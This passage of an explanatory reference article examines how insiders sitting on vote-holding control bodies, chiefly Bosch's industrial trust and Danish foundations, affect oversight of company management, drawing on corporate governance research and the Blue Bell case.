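# Personnel overlap between control trustees and company management

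## What is a vote-holder without a stake, and what counts as personnel overlap?

A company share usually carries both a vote on who runs the company and a claim on its profits. Some companies separate these rights by giving most of the votes to a small control body, such as a trust, a partnership or the board of a foundation, whose members gain little or nothing when the company does well. Other control bodies hold few or no shares but can appoint the company's directors. The arrangement is common in Northern Europe. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) lists Heineken, Ikea, Bertelsmann and Bosch among companies in which a nonprofit foundation has a controlling interest. It reports that such foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest corporations. The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic also have control bodies.

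The members of a control body often come from the company itself. Personnel overlap means that people who run or used to run the company, or people they picked, sit on the body that is supposed to control it.

### Votes without dividends

Halden is a fictional German pump maker with 3,000 employees and 10,000 shares. Near the end of her life, the founder gives 9,000 shares to a charity, 999 to her children, and the last one to a new trust with ten members. She also rewrites the company's articles so that the charity's shares carry no votes, the children's shares carry 10 votes in total, and the trust's share carries 90.

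In a good year Halden pays out €10 million, or €1,000 a share. The charity receives €9 million, the children €999,000 and the trust €1,000. The trust wins every shareholder vote by 90 to 10. If a competitor offered €500 million for the whole company, or €50,000 a share, an ordinary owner with 90 percent of the shares would give up €450 million by refusing. The trust would give up €50,000, and that money would have gone to the trust and not to its ten members, so the members have almost no financial reason to accept or reject the bid.

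The members of Halden's trust have no economic stake, that is, no right to the company's dividends or to the value of its shares. Bosch's trust has almost none. According to Bosch's *Corporate profile 2026* (2026), the trust has about 93 percent of the votes and 0.01 percent of the capital, while a charitable foundation has about 94 percent of the capital and no influence on strategy. The split is also meant to suit the foundation, which, according to Robert Bosch Stiftung's *The Bosch Constitution*, can work for the common good without having to question how the company does business.

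The typical Danish foundation differs in that it owns the shares it votes, so it has an economic stake, often a very large one, though its directors do not. Hansmann and Thomsen found that the directors earn a fixed fee, averaging a little over $13,000 a year, with no share options, and that a tenth of them earn nothing. Some cases later in this reference, including the Danish ones, therefore involve a real claim on profits. They are still useful because they show what happens when a company's own people sit on the body that controls it.

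### Why a founder would want this

Founders give votes to people without a financial stake because those people have less reason to chase a higher share price. On Hansmann and Thomsen's account, an entrepreneur who hands a company to a foundation wants a degree of immortality, with the company living on as a monument that commonly bears the founder's name. Leaving the company to the family would mean trusting grandchildren who are not yet born, and selling it would mean trusting the highest bidder. Members of a body who cannot profit from a sale at least lack the most obvious motive for going against the founder's wishes.

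The founder's wishes usually appear in a charter. The Danish Hempel Foundation's charter is typical. The foundation's first purpose is to secure the continuation and development of the Hempel companies, and it may spend profits on culture, science and other good causes only after that.

Some evidence suggests that the companies behave as founders hoped. Work by Thomsen on corporate time horizons found that foundation-owned companies survive longer, borrow less and score higher on an index of long-term thinking. They also replace their managers less often, which could reflect patience or a controlling board too friendly with management to fire anyone.

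Some of these structures were created for tax or control reasons rather than a founder's ideals. Until 1987, a Danish owner could avoid inheritance, wealth and capital gains taxes by giving shares to a foundation. Hansmann and Thomsen note that owners and managers in the Netherlands have often used foundations to avoid tax, extend a family's control or entrench managers.

### Money and people

Without a stake, a member's income and wealth don't depend on how well the company does, but the member may still not be independent of its managers. A member may have trained the executives the body now oversees, may owe the seat to one of them, or, after thirty years as a manager there, may still see the company as its managers do.

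Suppose Halden's trustees include a retired judge, who has quietly bought 200 shares from the founder's children, and Halden's former finance chief, who owns none. The judge would receive €10 million from the €500 million bid and has no particular view of the managers. The former finance chief would receive nothing, but the bidder plans to break up the division he built and dismiss the woman he chose as his successor. A rule against trustees owning shares would exclude the judge but not the former finance chief.

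The finance chief would not necessarily vote wrongly, and he may know better than anyone on the trust what that division is worth. But his fellow members cannot easily tell whether his vote is based on knowledge or loyalty, and he may not be able to tell either.

### Two boards, and a third body above them

In Germany, a control body influences management (the executives who run the company day to day) indirectly, because large companies have two boards. A management board runs the business, while a supervisory board appoints and dismisses the managers, sets their pay and must approve major decisions. Redenius-Hövermann and Strenger (2026) stress in *The Governance System of Germany* that the two boards are strictly separate and may not share any members. In a stock corporation, the power to appoint managers cannot be transferred, and a paper from the Frankfurt School points out that even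 the articles of association cannot give it to the shareholders' meeting.

In companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers and unions fill half of the supervisory board and shareholders elect the other half. The chair, usually someone from the shareholders' side, breaks ties.

Halden's supervisory board has twelve seats. With its 90 votes, the trust chooses who fills all six shareholder seats and, in practice, who chairs the board. So although the trust never appoints a chief executive itself, it picks the half of the board that can decide the appointment in a deadlock.

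German law keeps managers and their overseers apart by banning shared members between the two boards, but the ban does not extend to a trust above them. Bosch is a private limited company with the same two boards, and its chief executive, Stefan Hartung, joined the trust when he took the job in January 2022, as Bosch announced at the time. A chief executive in that position belongs to the body that holds most of the votes to elect the shareholders' half of the supervisory board, which oversees the chief executive.

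In most Danish foundations, the control body is a self-electing board. The founder names the first members, and after that the members choose their own successors. The only outsider who can remove them is a state regulator, and only for gross violations, which do not include poor profits. A minority of foundations have an outside appointer, a person or institution independent of both the company and the control body that chooses or approves members. For instance, the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the whole board of the foundation that controls the brewer Carlsberg.

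Self-election tends to preserve a body's original mix of members. If six of Halden's ten trustees are former managers, and a simple majority fills vacancies, those six can keep electing former managers indefinitely. Six outsiders could just as easily keep former managers out. A founder who chooses the first ten members may therefore influence what kind of person sits there fifty years later.

### Five kinds of overlap

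Overlap comes in five kinds, and one person can represent more than one of them.

- A current executive as member. Halden's chief executive sits on the trust while running the company.
- A former executive as member. The retired finance chief joins the trust. Some companies impose a cooling-off period, a stretch of time that must pass after leaving the company before a person may join.
- A dual seat. Someone on the trust also sits on the company's own board, which in a two-board company means the supervisory board.
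- A member whom management proposed or vetted. A professor who has never worked at Halden joins the trust because the chief executive suggested her, or because the chief executive had a chance to object and did not.
- A former executive as guest or adviser. The retired chief executive is not a member and has no vote, but attends the trust's meetings or advises it.

A member who is a current or former executive or employee of the company is an insider, and one who has never held a post there is an outside appointee. These labels do not correspond exactly to the five kinds. The professor would ordinarily count as an outside appointee, yet management was involved in her appointment. Someone with a dual seat may never have been an executive.

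Bosch combines different kinds of overlap. Its former finance chief, Stefan Asenkerschbaumer, has chaired both the trust and the supervisory board since 2022. Its former chief executive, Volkmar Denner, was to advise the company on quantum technology and attend the trust's meetings as a guest, so a count of voting members would leave him out.

Dual seats can serve a legitimate purpose, since somebody on the control body has to know what is going on in the company. Hansmann and Thomsen allow for this in their measure of managerial distance, meaning how separate a controlling foundation is from its company. They still count the two as separate if they share two directors, but not if they share three. When the same people make up both boards, they describe a group with "the awkward task of monitoring itself".

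Overlap is harder to identify when it comes from management's influence over who is selected. The law professor Clarke (2006) argues in *Setting the Record Straight* that a director without security of tenure will tend to answer to whoever made the appointment, so long as the job is worth having and there is no opposing influence. A trustee who comes up for renewal every three years is therefore probably less free to go against whoever appointed them than one who cannot lose the seat. Outsiders can rarely see this kind of overlap. When Bosch announced in 2026 that Alexander Birken, of the retail company Otto Group, would join its trust, it described his career but did not mention who had proposed him.

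### Independent of whom, and for what?

The term "independent trustee" does not specify whether the trustee is independent of current management, the company as an institution, the founder's family or the investors.

Independence from management is most easily confused with independence from the company. The first means having no tie to the people now in charge, and the second means having no tie to the institution, such as a career there, old projects to defend, or a lasting sense of belonging. An engineer who left Halden fifteen years ago and has never met the present executives is independent of management but not of the company. The chief executive's brother-in-law, who has never set foot in the factory, is independent of the company but not of management.

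The German Corporate Governance Code, a set of recommendations for listed companies, has one test for independence from "the company and its Management Board" and another for independence from a controlling shareholder. One warning sign under the first test is a seat on the management board within the previous two years. That may be long enough for old colleagues to move on and for the executive's last decisions to play out, but it is much less clear that it would weaken an attachment to the company formed over thirty years.

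The family and the investors have other interests. Halden's children live partly on its dividends and might like larger ones. In Denmark, about a tenth of foundation directors come from the founding family, although Hansmann and Thomsen estimate that around half of the foundations no longer have any family tie. Outside appointees also have ties. Gerd Chrzanowski, who runs the retailer Schwarz Group, left Bosch's trust in March 2026 because the two companies' businesses had begun to overlap.

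The purpose is also missing. Clarke's main point is that the right definition of an independent director depends on what the director is for, and his best example is share ownership. The New York Stock Exchange did not treat even a large shareholding as a bar to independence, because it was concerned about management, and a large shareholder has good reason to keep managers honest. Chinese regulators denied independent status to anyone with 1 percent of the shares, because they were concerned about large shareholders exploiting small ones.

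According to a 2024 post on the Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs, boards now have to restrain managers who pursue profit too hard at least as much as managers who slack. The post argues that a lack of ties to management is too narrow a test for that job, and that independent thought matters more. That is a fair point, but a candidate's independence of thought is harder to check than their ties, which can be looked up.

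Suppose Halden's managers want to borrow €300 million to buy a rival. If the trust exists to protect profit, its members should ask whether the purchase will earn more than the loan costs. If it exists to keep Halden in business, they should ask whether the company could survive a bad decade with that debt. If the founder's charter commits Halden to affordable pumps for poor regions, they should ask whether the rival's factories would serve that aim or displace it. The former finance chief is well suited to answer the second question, but less obviously the third, because he spent his career on a different question.

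Bosch's trust is responsible for protecting the company's long-term existence and financial independence. Attachment to the company arguably qualifies someone for that job, as long as it does not become attachment to particular managers. The same attachment would be a handicap in a body meant to hold a company to a public mission, sometimes against the company's own interests.

Clarke thinks it is a mistake to require that a control body have no ties to anyone. He argues that when the rules exclude any link to management or to the company's fortunes, directors have no consistent incentives, and nobody can predict what they will do. His concern applies fully to a trust of ten strangers without a stake.

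Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that directors can come to identify with the founder's mission and act as the founder's stand-ins. They cite Danish savings banks that became foundation-controlled companies under a 1988 law and had no celebrated founder to identify with. Of the 17 that converted, 6 survived to 2009, and critics put part of the blame on lax monitoring by the foundations' directors. This evidence is suggestive at most, since banks under every sort of owner failed in many countries in those years. Their main data, from 110 Danish companies, cannot settle the question either, because the results fit both the idea that distance from management helps directors identify with the founder and the simpler idea that it stops management from winning the directors over.

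## Who has sat on Bosch's voting trust?

Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand KG, a partnership, controls Bosch with most of the votes and almost none of the capital. Bosch translates "Industrietreuhand" as "industrial trust." Bosch's 2024 annual report, *Ambitions*, gives the dividend for that year as €186 million. The trust would have received about €18,600 of that, and the charitable foundation about €175 million.

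The founder's descendants hold the remaining 7 percent of the votes. Robert Bosch Stiftung, the charitable foundation, announced that they would keep only 0.001 percent of the capital at the end of a transfer of shares that began in 1964. So practically nobody who votes at Bosch gains much, as an owner, when the company pays a larger dividend.

The trust is a German limited partnership (the "KG" in its name), so its members are partners, usually ten. Two are general partners, whom Bosch also calls managing partners. They run the partnership and are liable for its debts. The others are limited partners, who risk only what they have put in. One general partner chairs the meeting where the partners make decisions.

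### The ten partners at the end of 2024

| Partner | Background | Position in the trust | Seat on Bosch's supervisory board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stefan Asenkerschbaumer | Former finance chief and deputy chief executive of Bosch | General partner, chair | Yes, as chair |
| Stefan Hartung | Chief executive of Bosch | Limited partner | No |
| Christian Fischer | Deputy chief executive of Bosch | Limited partner | No |
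| Christof Bosch | Spokesperson for the founder's family | Limited partner | Yes |
| Eberhard Veit | Former head of Festo, an engineering company | General partner | Yes |
| Michael Kaschke | Former head of Carl Zeiss, an optics company | Limited partner | Yes |
| Peter Spuhler | Majority shareholder and chair of Stadler Rail, a Swiss train maker | Limited partner | Yes |
| Renate Köcher | Managing director of the Allensbach Institute, a polling organisation | Limited partner | Yes |
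| Elgar Fleisch | Professor of information management at St. Gallen and ETH Zurich | Limited partner | Yes |
| Lino Guzzella | Former president of ETH Zurich | Limited partner | No |

Three of the ten partners were insiders, one represented the family, and six had made their careers elsewhere. Bosch's annual report lists the partners but not their voting weights in the trust. If each had one vote, the three insiders would have needed three more votes to carry a decision.

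The last column matters more than that count suggests, because trust partners held seven of the ten shareholder seats on Bosch's twenty-member supervisory board. The other three belonged to Martina Koederitz, who came from IBM, the economist Beatrice Weder di Mauro, and Matthias Madelung, a trustee of the charitable foundation. The trust and the supervisory board would not count as separate under Hansmann and Thomsen's standard for Danish foundations, which allows two shared directors.

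German law barred Hartung and Fischer from the supervisory board because they were managers. Guzzella was therefore the only partner who could have sat there but did not. The trust stands above both the management board and the supervisory board, and nine of its ten partners also sat on one of them.

In 2024, for example, Bosch announced the $8 billion purchase of a heating and air-conditioning business from Johnson Controls and Hitachi, the largest acquisition in its history. Hartung and Fischer sat on the management board that pursued the deal, and Bosch later credited it to Fischer's leadership. Seven trust partners sat on the supervisory board, which held extra meetings about the deal and approved it. Guzzella was the only partner who had not already dealt with the purchase in another role, so the trust was poorly placed to take a fresh look at whether the deal was a good one.

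Trust members who attend the supervisory board hear about a troubled division from the managers, months before it would show up in the accounts. That is a good reason for some partners to sit on both bodies, but it is less clear why seven need to.

### The chair

In *History of a Global Enterprise*, the business historians Bähr and Erker call the trust the "real center of power" at Bosch. They had unrestricted access to the company's archives and drew on the minutes of the partners' meetings, so they were in a good position to judge. If they are right, the trust's chair is at least as important as the chief executive.

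Franz Fehrenbach was Bosch's chief executive until 2012. On July 1 of that year he became chair of both the trust and the supervisory board, and Bosch announced that he would retire from both at the end of 2021. Asenkerschbaumer, finance chief since 2010 and deputy chief executive since 2013, left the management board on December 31, 2021 and took over both chairs the next day. Hermann Scholl, the group's honorary chairman, came before them. Bosch's annual report lists him as a former chief executive, managing partner of the trust and chair of the supervisory board.

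Asenkerschbaumer moved directly from the management board, where he had served with Hartung since 2013 and with Fischer since 2018, to the chair of the supervisory board. He now led the body that would judge both of them, and he had to assess the results of investments he had helped to plan and finance.

He has more power there than an ordinary member because the chair breaks ties. If all ten employee representatives opposed a plant closure and all ten shareholder representatives supported it, Asenkerschbaumer would decide, and until 2021 he was one of the managers who proposed such measures. He mentions no tied vote in his published account of the board's work in 2024. But both sides know who would win one, and that probably affects how they negotiate.

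Asenkerschbaumer was also in the trust before he chaired it. He joined as a limited partner in January 2018, while he was finance chief, and remained an executive for his first four years in the trust. Fischer joined in 2022, while he was deputy chief executive, and became chief executive in 2026.

### From four insiders to two

Outsiders hold more of the trust's seats than they did in 2018. The table compares three dates. Its first column comes from a Bosch announcement carried by EuropaWire (2017), and its second from Bosch's announcement of the 2022 changes. The third starts with the partner list on Bosch's press site, which still includes two people who have left, and applies the changes Bosch announced in 2026.

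| | January 2018 | January 2022 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General partners | Fehrenbach, Malchow | Asenkerschbaumer, Veit | Asenkerschbaumer, Veit |
| Serving Bosch executives | Denner, Asenkerschbaumer | Hartung, Fischer | Fischer |
| Former Bosch executives | Fehrenbach, Malchow | Asenkerschbaumer | Asenkerschbaumer |
| Founder's family | Christof Bosch | Christof Bosch | Christof Bosch |
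| Others | Guzzella, Hambrecht, Josefsson, Köcher, Rinderknecht | Fleisch, Guzzella, Kaschke, Köcher, Spuhler, Veit | Birken, Fleisch, Guzzella, Kaschke, Spuhler, Veit |
| Insiders | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 9 |

The July 2026 column has nine names because Bosch did not name anyone to take Hartung's seat when it announced his departure. If the partners give the seat to another executive, the trust will again have three insiders out of ten. Neither of Bosch's two current deputy chief executives, Markus Forschner and Markus Heyn, is in the trust. There is a precedent for appointing a deputy, since the chief executive and his deputy both joined in 2022.

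The change of general partners in 2022 probably mattered more than the fall in the headcount. In 2018 the general partners were Fehrenbach and Wolfgang Malchow, both retired Bosch managers. Malchow had spent eight years on the management board as director of industrial relations. When they retired at the end of 2021, Asenkerschbaumer replaced Fehrenbach and Veit replaced Malchow. Since then one of the two people who run the trust, Veit, has come from outside Bosch, though the chair still went to Asenkerschbaumer, the insider.

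New members have not always been outsiders. In 2018 Asenkerschbaumer took over the seat of Siegfried Dais, a former deputy chief executive who had been in the trust since 2007. Replacing a retired executive with a serving one kept the number of insiders the same but tied the trust more closely to current management.

The outsiders have changed too. In 2018 the five included Jürgen Hambrecht, who chaired the supervisory board of the chemical company BASF; Lars Josefsson, who had run the Swedish energy company Vattenfall; and Urs Rinderknecht, formerly of the bank UBS. All three had left by 2022. Veit, Spuhler and Fleisch joined in 2019, when Bosch also announced Spuhler's seat on the supervisory board.

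Several of the outsiders sat on Bosch's supervisory board before they joined the trust. Köcher joined the board in 2012 and the trust in 2016. Fleisch and Kaschke were new to the board in 2016, according to Automotive World's *Changes in the composition of Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand KG*, and joined the trust in 2019 and 2022 respectively. All three had made their careers elsewhere, but had overseen and worked with Bosch's managers for three to six years before becoming trustees. Whether they count as outside appointees depends on whether a supervisory board seat counts as a post at the company.

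The rosters fit two explanations of this pattern. The trust may be using the supervisory board as a long trial, to see who asks good questions and does the reading. Or the trial may favour people who get on well with the managers, since the trust would be unlikely to choose someone who had spent four years annoying them. Telling the two apart would require knowing which supervisory board members the trust passed over, and why.

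None of the three rosters includes a works council member or a union official. Employees have seats on the supervisory board but none in the trust. Most of the outsiders have run large organisations. When Köcher, the head of a polling institute, left in 2025, the trust replaced her with Gerd Chrzanowski, the head of Schwarz Group, the retail group that owns Lidl and Kaufland.

Köcher's departure slightly loosened the tie between the two bodies. Her seat on the supervisory board went to Martina Merz, who was not a trust partner, which reduced the number of dual seats from seven to six. But Merz was another former Bosch manager, having spent half of her nearly 30 years as a manager in the car industry at Bosch, according to the company.

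### Two departures in 2026

In October 2025 Bosch announced that it had renewed Hartung's contract for five years, until 2031. Eight months later it announced that he was leaving. *Bosch names Christian Fischer as CEO in unexpected leadership change* (More and Orusov, Reuters) notes that a profit slump preceded the change. Bosch's operating profit fell from €3.1 billion in 2024 to €1.8 billion in 2025.

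Bosch instead emphasized that Hartung was leaving at his own request, in close consultation and agreement with the shareholders. He would step down from both the trust and the management board on June 30, 2026. At Bosch, "the shareholders" chiefly means the trust, because it has the votes, so the company was describing an agreement between its chief executive and a body he belonged to. Bosch did not say in the announcement whether Hartung took part in the partners' discussions about his future, either then or when his contract came up the previous autumn.

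What we can learn from this episode depends on why he left. If the other partners had lost confidence in him, then a seat in the trust does not protect a chief executive from his fellow partners, and the overlap is somewhat less worrying. If he simply wanted to do something else, as Bosch says, we learn nothing about how the trust would treat a chief executive who wanted to stay. The public evidence is too thin for either critics or defenders to rely on.

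Hartung's departure shows that his seat depended on his job. Three successive chief executives (Volkmar Denner, Hartung and Fischer) have sat in the trust while running the company. Former chief executives' roles have varied. Fehrenbach, Denner's predecessor, went on to chair the trust. Denner gave up his membership but was to keep attending meetings as a guest, and Bosch announced no end date for this. Hartung planned to work outside the Bosch group, and Bosch announced no continuing role for him.

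A guest has no vote, but retired executives at Bosch have had influence without one. Bähr and Erker open their history with a memorandum that Hans L. Merkle, a former head of the company, wrote in July 1996 to Scholl, then chief executive, and to Marcus Bierich, who chaired the trust. Merkle had long since given up his executive posts and was honorary chairman. He warned that claims by the founder's heirs might threaten the company's constitution, and he saw a comparable risk in a plan to let scholars write its history. Bähr and Erker give these misgivings as the main reason that no history based on the company's archives appeared during his lifetime. Denner wanted to return to research, and his presence may be harmless, but counting only votes would have missed Merkle's influence too.

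The other departure came three months before Hartung's. Chrzanowski had joined the trust in April 2025 and left on March 31, 2026. Bosch said both sides had agreed to this as a precaution, to avoid potential conflicts of interest. It did not specify which of the two groups' businesses overlapped, though Schwarz Group has an IT and digital division alongside its shops. Alexander Birken, who chairs Otto Group's supervisory board, took the seat the next day.

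Bosch thus treated a potential conflict of interest as sufficient reason for a partner to leave, without suggesting that Chrzanowski had done anything wrong. Yet Hartung and Fischer kept their seats throughout. An executive partner also has a direct conflict of interest, since the trust chooses the people who oversee him. By the precautionary standard that Bosch applied to Chrzanowski, a serving chief executive would seem to be a strong candidate for removal.

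There is a case for treating competitors more strictly than the company's own chief executives. A competitor in the trust might learn Bosch's plans in a single meeting and use them against the company, whereas a chief executive already knows the plans and normally wants the company to prosper. Since the founder charged the trust with keeping Bosch alive and financially independent, it makes sense to guard most carefully against people who might gain from its decline. But this argument doesn't address the danger that the trust will be too gentle with the managers. A rule that executives leave the room when the partners discuss them would reduce part of that danger without anyone losing a seat. Bosch's announcements mention no such rule, though one may exist.

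### How someone becomes a partner

The trust's partners are easy to identify, but it is much harder to find out who picked them. The trust's origins are well documented. Robert Bosch died in 1942 and left a will, a set of guidelines and a group of executors to manage his estate. Bähr and Erker describe long arguments between the executors and the family shareholders about what the will required. In 1964 a new constitution established the structure that still exists. The shares went mainly to the foundation, and Robert Bosch Stiftung explains that the votes attached to them passed to the trust because a charity does not engage in business. The trust grew out of the group of executors.

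Bähr and Erker call the trust's partners a "select circle of independent businessmen" in one passage. In another, they describe the 1964 settlement as being about how to divide the voting rights between the family and management, and mention no independent party. The German original, *Bosch*, contains both descriptions, so the apparent conflict does not come from the translation. Both may be accurate. Since 2018, the trust's rosters have included independent business people and managers in varying proportions, and a manager or former manager has chaired it.

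The best evidence of how new partners are chosen is a phrase in Auto Components India, which reported in 2014 that the partners "have decided to accept" Malchow as of July 1. If that is the normal procedure, the trust elects its own members, as most of the Danish foundation boards do. Self-election would also fit the trust's descent from a group of executors, who had no electorate to answer to. Partners evidently serve fixed terms, because Bosch attributed both Dais's retirement in 2017 and Köcher's in 2025 to the end of a term of office.

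Beyond that, Bosch's announcements of the changes in 2018, 2022, 2025 and 2026 do not disclose who proposes a candidate, how large a majority must approve one, whether anybody outside the trust has a veto, or how the partners could remove one of their own who refused to go. The 2024 annual report lists the partners' names, home towns and positions but not how they are selected. Written rules presumably exist, since a partnership that controls a company with €91 billion in sales is unlikely to rely on custom alone, and Bosch may have set them out elsewhere.

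The most important missing detail is whether the executive partners vote on new members. If they do, Hartung and Fischer had a say in admitting Chrzanowski in 2025 and Birken in 2026, and each new member then gained a vote on who sits on the supervisory board that oversees Hartung and Fischer. If the executive partners abstain, this is much less of a concern, although they may still have suggested the candidates.

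### Do Bosch's managers supervise themselves?

*Vertrauen zerstören als Geschäftsprinzip* ("Destroying trust as a business principle"), an article in the German newspaper taz, accuses Bosch of closing sites without need and cutting jobs. It blames managers who, it says, want nothing to do with the old Bosch and supervise themselves. The group's workforce fell from about 429,000 at the end of 2023 to about 413,000 at the end of 2025, although those figures also reflect businesses that Bosch bought and sold.

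The accusation about supervision is wrong if taken literally. No serving manager can sit on the supervisory board, employees fill half of it, and insiders have been a minority in the trust on every roster since 2018. If the partners vote as equals, outsiders have had enough votes to block the managers. A weaker version of the accusation holds up better. The chief executive belongs to the trust, which chooses half of the supervisory board, and a former colleague from the management board leads both bodies. Nearly all the other partners have already dealt with management's plans elsewhere before they meet as owners.

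Bosch says the trust lets it plan for the long term and invest heavily before any return is in sight, because the partners exercise what it calls the entrepreneurial ownership functions in line with the founder's will. Its 2025 accounts are consistent with that. Operating profit fell to 2 percent of sales, but Bosch still spent €7.9 billion on research and development, slightly more than the year before, and equity covered more than 40 percent of its assets. *Bosch*, published by stewards.gr, a site that promotes this kind of ownership, credits the structure with preserving the founder's innovative strength and social commitment.

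These are arguments for keeping the votes away from people who want dividends, but not for giving some of those votes to executives. A trust of ten partners who had never worked at Bosch would have the same 93 percent of the votes, the same lack of a stake and the same freedom to wait twenty years for a return. To justify the executives' seats, Bosch would have to show that their presence improves the trust's decisions. It does not attempt this in its public statements, which mostly praise the individuals.

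The two sides disagree most over the founder's will. In the 2024 annual report, Hartung wrote that Bosch needs high earnings and a solid balance sheet to secure the long-term development its founder had in mind, and acknowledged that the necessary adjustments would hurt the employees affected. taz judges the same cuts against Bosch's old reputation for social responsibility. Both can appeal to Robert Bosch, who wanted the company to last and also to do good. Bähr and Erker write of the partners' "quasi-permanent 'jurisdiction'" over the founder's principles, which have governed matters such as when the company may borrow or enter a partnership. When the trust considers whether closing a factory is faithful to the will, the chief executive who wants to close it is one of the trustees deciding.

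## How can members with no money at stake still depend on the company?

A chief executive who helps decide whether his own plant closure is faithful to the founder's will is checking his own work. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, explain why most large organizations try to avoid that. They divide a decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out, and monitoring the results and setting rewards. They call the first and third steps, which usually fall to the same people, decision management, and the second and fourth decision control. One person can manage some decisions and control others, but nobody should have exclusive power to do both for the same decision.

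An owner who runs her own shop can both make decisions and oversee them, because she bears the cost of her own mistakes. Fama and Jensen argue that when decision-makers bear little of the financial consequences, organizations tend to survive only if they give these two jobs to different people. As evidence, they note that listed companies, large partnerships and charities all have boards at the top. They do not compare organizations that split the jobs with similar ones that don't.

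Halden's trustees bear almost none of the consequences of the company's decisions. Suppose the former finance chief, now a trustee, proposed a €60 million foundry in his last year as an executive, and the trust is now reviewing it. A review is meant to involve someone who did not make the decision, but he helped make this one. If the foundry is losing money, the trustees should also consider whether the managers responsible for it should keep their jobs, and some of them worked with him on the proposal.

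Fama and Jensen expect the boards of listed companies to include several managers, along with outsiders whom the managers nominated, because managers know the business and a hostile takeover remains as a last resort if the board fails. Nonprofits have no shares for a raider to buy, and Fama and Jensen observe that their boards therefore have few or no staff as voting members, and that the members are usually large donors who serve without pay. No raider can take over Halden either, because its trust holds 90 percent of the votes, and the trustees have donated nothing. By this reasoning, the case against insiders is stronger at Halden than at a listed company.

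Fama and Jensen say little about how doing both jobs leads people astray. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, Hansmann and Thomsen (2013) suggest it can happen through lobbying by the company's staff, a member's sense of identity, or ordinary errors of judgment. Gratitude, ambition and dependence on managers for information can do similar damage.

### Information and lobbying

Trustees usually learn about the company from the people who run it. Fama and Jensen describe university trustees, mostly donors with no expertise in teaching or research, who rely on reports from faculty committees and on reviews by outside academics.

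A sceptical trustee who allows for bias in what managers tell her still depends on them for information. Milgrom and Roberts (1990) give the example of the US Congress, which relies on the military for the information it needs to set military budgets. Congress knows that the services may distort what they report, but it cannot separate rivalry between them, personal ambition and real concern for national security. Even if it could, it would still not know what the officers knew.

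At Halden, the retired judge might suspect that the managers are too keen on buying the rival and discount their profit forecast by a fifth. But if the managers left out that the rival's largest customer is about to leave, she won't learn this by discounting the forecast.

The consequences can be much worse than a bad purchase. *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (Atkins and Lockwood, 2019) describes a listeria outbreak in ice cream from the American company Blue Bell Creameries, which caused three deaths and a total recall. According to Midpage's *Marchand II v. Barnhill*, the shareholder who sued alleged that the board had no food-safety committee and no system for regular reports, and that its minutes showed no discussion of repeated positive tests for listeria. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed in 2019 because it found the allegations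 strong enough, without deciding whether they were true.

Lobbying is a more active version of the same problem. Milgrom and Roberts use the term "influence costs" for what an organization loses when its members try to sway decisions for their own benefit. These losses include the time people spend lobbying, the bad decisions that result, and the losses caused by the organization's efforts to prevent lobbying. The problem remains even when the decision-maker is honest and intelligent. If she announces that she will ignore lobbyists, they will keep trying because everyone knows she will want to act on anything useful they bring her.

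Suppose Halden's trust is considering whether to sell a pump plant. The head of the plant invites the trustees for a tour, has her staff spend a month on the presentation, and phones the former finance chief, now a trustee, at home because he hired her. She can influence the trustees this way without lying. If the trust had no insiders, she could still give the tour and the presentation, but she probably wouldn't make the phone call.

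Milgrom and Roberts discuss limiting contact between decision-makers and the people affected, and point out that this also deprives the decision-makers of useful information. Their evidence is mostly illustrative. For example, the conglomerate Tenneco bought Houston Oil and Minerals and resolved to run it independently, but 34 percent of Houston's managers left within a year. Milgrom and Roberts infer that the most likely explanation is a mix of mistaken interference and lobbying, perhaps by employees elsewhere in Tenneco who envied Houston's pay. Hansmann and Thomsen cite a study of multinationals by Carlin, Charlton and Mayer, which found that subsidiaries invested more efficiently when they were physically further from the parent company. This fits the idea that distance weakens lobbying, although distance also changes many other things.

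### Loyalty and old decisions

Akerlof and Kranton (2005), in *Identity and the Economics of Organizations*, add loyalty to the standard economic model of a worker. In their model, a worker's satisfaction U is

U = ln y − e + I − t |e* − e|

Here y is the worker's income and e is her effort. I is the satisfaction she gets from seeing herself as a certain kind of person, such as a loyal employee, e* is the effort that such a person ought to make, and t is how much it bothers her to fall short. Akerlof and Kranton call a worker who identifies with the firm an insider, whatever her employment record. Such a worker feels bad when she acts against the firm's interests, so the firm can motivate her with smaller bonuses.

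The model concerns employees, but it also helps explain how trustees vote. A trustee's fee is the same however he votes, so income doesn't affect his choice. The main remaining influence is the discomfort of acting out of character, so identity has more relative weight than it would if he had money at stake.

It therefore matters which group the trustee identifies with. The former finance chief may think of himself as a Halden man, and then breaking up the company would feel like a betrayal at any price. Akerlof and Kranton also consider workers who identify with their immediate group instead of the firm. These workers treat a supervisor as an outsider if he reports on them to management, and as one of their own if he doesn't. A trustee with a dual seat may face a similar choice. If she tells the trust everything she hears on the supervisory board, the managers may become guarded around her,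 but if she doesn't, she is of little use to the trust.

A trustee can also identify with the trust itself, and Hansmann and Thomsen expect this more where a foundation is more distinct from its company. Fama and Jensen make a related point about the Roman Catholic Church, which lacks the usual board of donors. A priest's training is of little use in other organizations, and the Church gives him a lifetime contract, so he has an interest in its survival. A former executive's attachment to Bosch may likewise give him an interest in the company's survival, but it does not help him judge whether its current managers are good.

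Loyalty to employers is common. In a 1991 survey of Americans, 82 percent of employees disagreed that they had little loyalty to their organization, and 90 percent said they were proud to work for it. Akerlof and Kranton acknowledge that these answers do not explain where the loyalty came from. The respondents were also still employed, so the survey doesn't measure how much of their loyalty survives retirement.

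Errors of judgment can have the same effect even when a member feels no loyalty to the managers. Hansmann and Thomsen list overconfidence, over-commitment, confirmation bias and groupthink. If Halden's foundry needs another €40 million, the trust should ask only whether the finished foundry will be worth more than €40 million. The man who proposed spending the first €60 million will find it hard to separate that question from whether he was right.

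Groupthink requires only that the same people discuss the same plans together for long enough, and three years on a supervisory board might suffice. Hansmann and Thomsen expect a board that stays out of daily management to suffer less from these errors.

### Gratitude and ambition

Blue Bell's board included its former finance chief, W. J. Rankin, who had worked at the company for 28 years before he retired in 2014, according to Woodruff Sawyer. The Kruse family, which controlled the company, had promoted him and given a substantial sum to a local college, which then named a building after him. The trial court did not think this compromised him, but the Delaware Supreme Court saw reasonable doubt about whether he could decide impartially on a lawsuit against management. Rankin had once voted to split the roles of chair and chief executive, but the Supreme Court did not think that settled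 the matter.

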